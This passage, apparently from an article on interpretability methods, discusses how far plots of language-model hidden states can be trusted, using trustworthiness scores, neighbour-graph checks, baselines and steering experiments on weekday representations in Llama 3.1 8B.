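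Agreement between the two plots is evidence that the pattern exists in the neighbour graph and did not come from one program's way of arranging points. Wen and colleagues set UMAP to 300 neighbours, 20 times the default, so the strands probably don't depend on one narrow choice of neighbourhood. But if the graph distorts the data, for example by hiding how small a gap is, both plots will show the same distortion.

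Measurements in the original space are more independent of the plot. Wen and colleagues calculated distances among the 2,560-dimensional states without projecting them. Along the chains, states farther from a middle cluster also had a larger or smaller pending carry, as the plot suggested. The exceptions were chains that would have to connect 9 with 0.

### Scores for a plot

A common score for a plot is its trustworthiness. For each of $n$ states, take the $k$ nearest points in the plot and look up how they rank as neighbours in the original space. If $r(i,j)$ is the original rank of state $j$ among the neighbours of state $i$, the score is

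$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\ \sum_{j}\max\big(0,\ r(i,j)-k\big)$$

where the inner sum covers the $k$ plotted neighbours. A perfect plot scores 1, and a random arrangement scores about 0.5 when $k$ is small compared with $n$. A companion score, continuity, counts original neighbours that the plot has moved away.

With $k = 50$, Wen and colleagues measured 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. For 10,000 states, even 0.995 means that a plotted neighbour ranks on average about 47 places outside the true 50. The comparison favours t-SNE and UMAP, which, unlike PCA, try to preserve neighbours. None of the three scores measures the sizes of gaps, so an impostor dataset whose neighbours have the same order as the original's would get the same score for the same plot.

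van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, object that such scores are hard to interpret for a single plot and depend on the choice of $k$. They also cannot tell whether a missing cluster is absent from the data or lost in the drawing. Their alternative is to examine the neighbour graph before any plotting. Given labels for the states, precision is the share of a state's connections, by weight, that lead to states with the same label. Recall is the share of same-label states that it connects to. If the graph does not connect states with the same label, no arrangement of points can recover the cluster. If it does and the plot shows nothing, the arrangement is at fault. For the sums, precision with the carry as the label would measure how well the graph separates the strands.

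### Shuffled data and untrained models

Readers need a baseline to compare a plot with. One option is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the states, which keeps the spread of every coordinate but destroys the relations between them. Shuffling the round cloud of random points this way would produce another random cloud, and UMAP would draw patches in that one too, so a reader who saw both plots would not mistake the patches for structure.

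Another option is to plot the states of an untrained model with the same architecture, which Ning and colleagues did not do. If its attention and feed-forward outputs also separated, the gap would reflect how the components are built rather than what they have learned. The same comparison, described earlier, showed that the jumps between stable regions come from training, while the straight line in sorted logits does not.

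### Interventions near the output

To test whether a model uses the pattern in a plot, researchers change a hidden state and observe the output, since neither scores nor controls can show this. For one chain, Wen and colleagues averaged the states where the model writes 4 with a carry of 1 and those where it writes 5 with a carry of 2, then shifted individual states along the line between the two averages. States in the middle of a cluster needed a shift of about 0.5 to change the digit, while two mistaken states near the boundary needed only 0.1 and 0.3.

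This test could hardly have failed, because it changed the state just before the final normalisation and the unembedding. Every state that leads to 5 gives 5 a higher logit than 4, and every state that leads to 4 does the opposite. Moving from one average towards the other must therefore favour 5, whatever the strands represent, and states with small margins must switch sooner. A better test of whether the strands matter would change the carry in an earlier layer and check whether the rest of the network then adds it correctly.

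### Moving a state along a curve of weekdays

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested a whole curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and recorded hidden states at layer 28 of 32. They reduced the states to 64 principal components, averaged them for each of the seven answers, and joined the averages in calendar order with a smooth closed curve. They built a second curve from the model's normal output probabilities for the seven days and for all other tokens combined.

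They then replaced the model's hidden state with 50 points in turn along a path from one day to another. One path followed the curve, and the other was straight. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some cases the tokens that don't name days became more probable than any single day near the middle.

They measured how far each output distribution $p$ was from the nearest distribution $q$ on the output curve, using $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the total for each path, averaged over pairs of start and end points, along with the results for three similar tasks.

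| Task | Along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards from the output, searching for hidden states that would make it follow its own curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The curve was also the better match for months, letters and ages. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls such curves a practical blueprint for steering models.

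The curve has an advantage partly because it was drawn through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday, and those states produce the answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday." Straight segments joining the same averages would also pass through those states, so only a comparison with that path can show whether the smooth shape between the days matters. The researchers also chose the averages and their order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) avoids this step by learning the curved surface from the data without labels.

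### A ring or seven separate states

A smooth curve through the averages for the seven days of the week can lead readers to assume that points between Monday and Tuesday mean something in between. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this assumption in the same Llama model and found little support for it.

They first moved the change to layer 2. The output then hardly varied near each day and switched quickly between days, as in the stable regions described by Janiak and colleagues. Small changes affected later layers least at the seven days, and these insensitive zones extended outwards from the ring like spokes. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother result, probably because few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a jump. The stepped pattern at layer 2 also appeared with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions.

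Next they looked for text that would fill the gaps between days. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", later hours shifted the state towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving a state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

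When a sentence divided a flight between two days, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", states moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring rather than around the ring towards the other day. These states therefore did not fill the gaps either.

In ordinary web text, states for the same weekday were scattered widely across the plane, which at first seemed to contradict this. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven states from each one. The scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. The text before the weekday had shifted all seven states together, so points in a plot of the raw states had appeared to lie between the days.

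Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is not yet a proven sign of a natural state, and that the logits for weekday names account for much, but not all, of the pattern. A week also has only seven days. Colours vary continuously, so repeating the experiments on a curve of colours could show whether a language model ever uses the space between the points that researchers connect.
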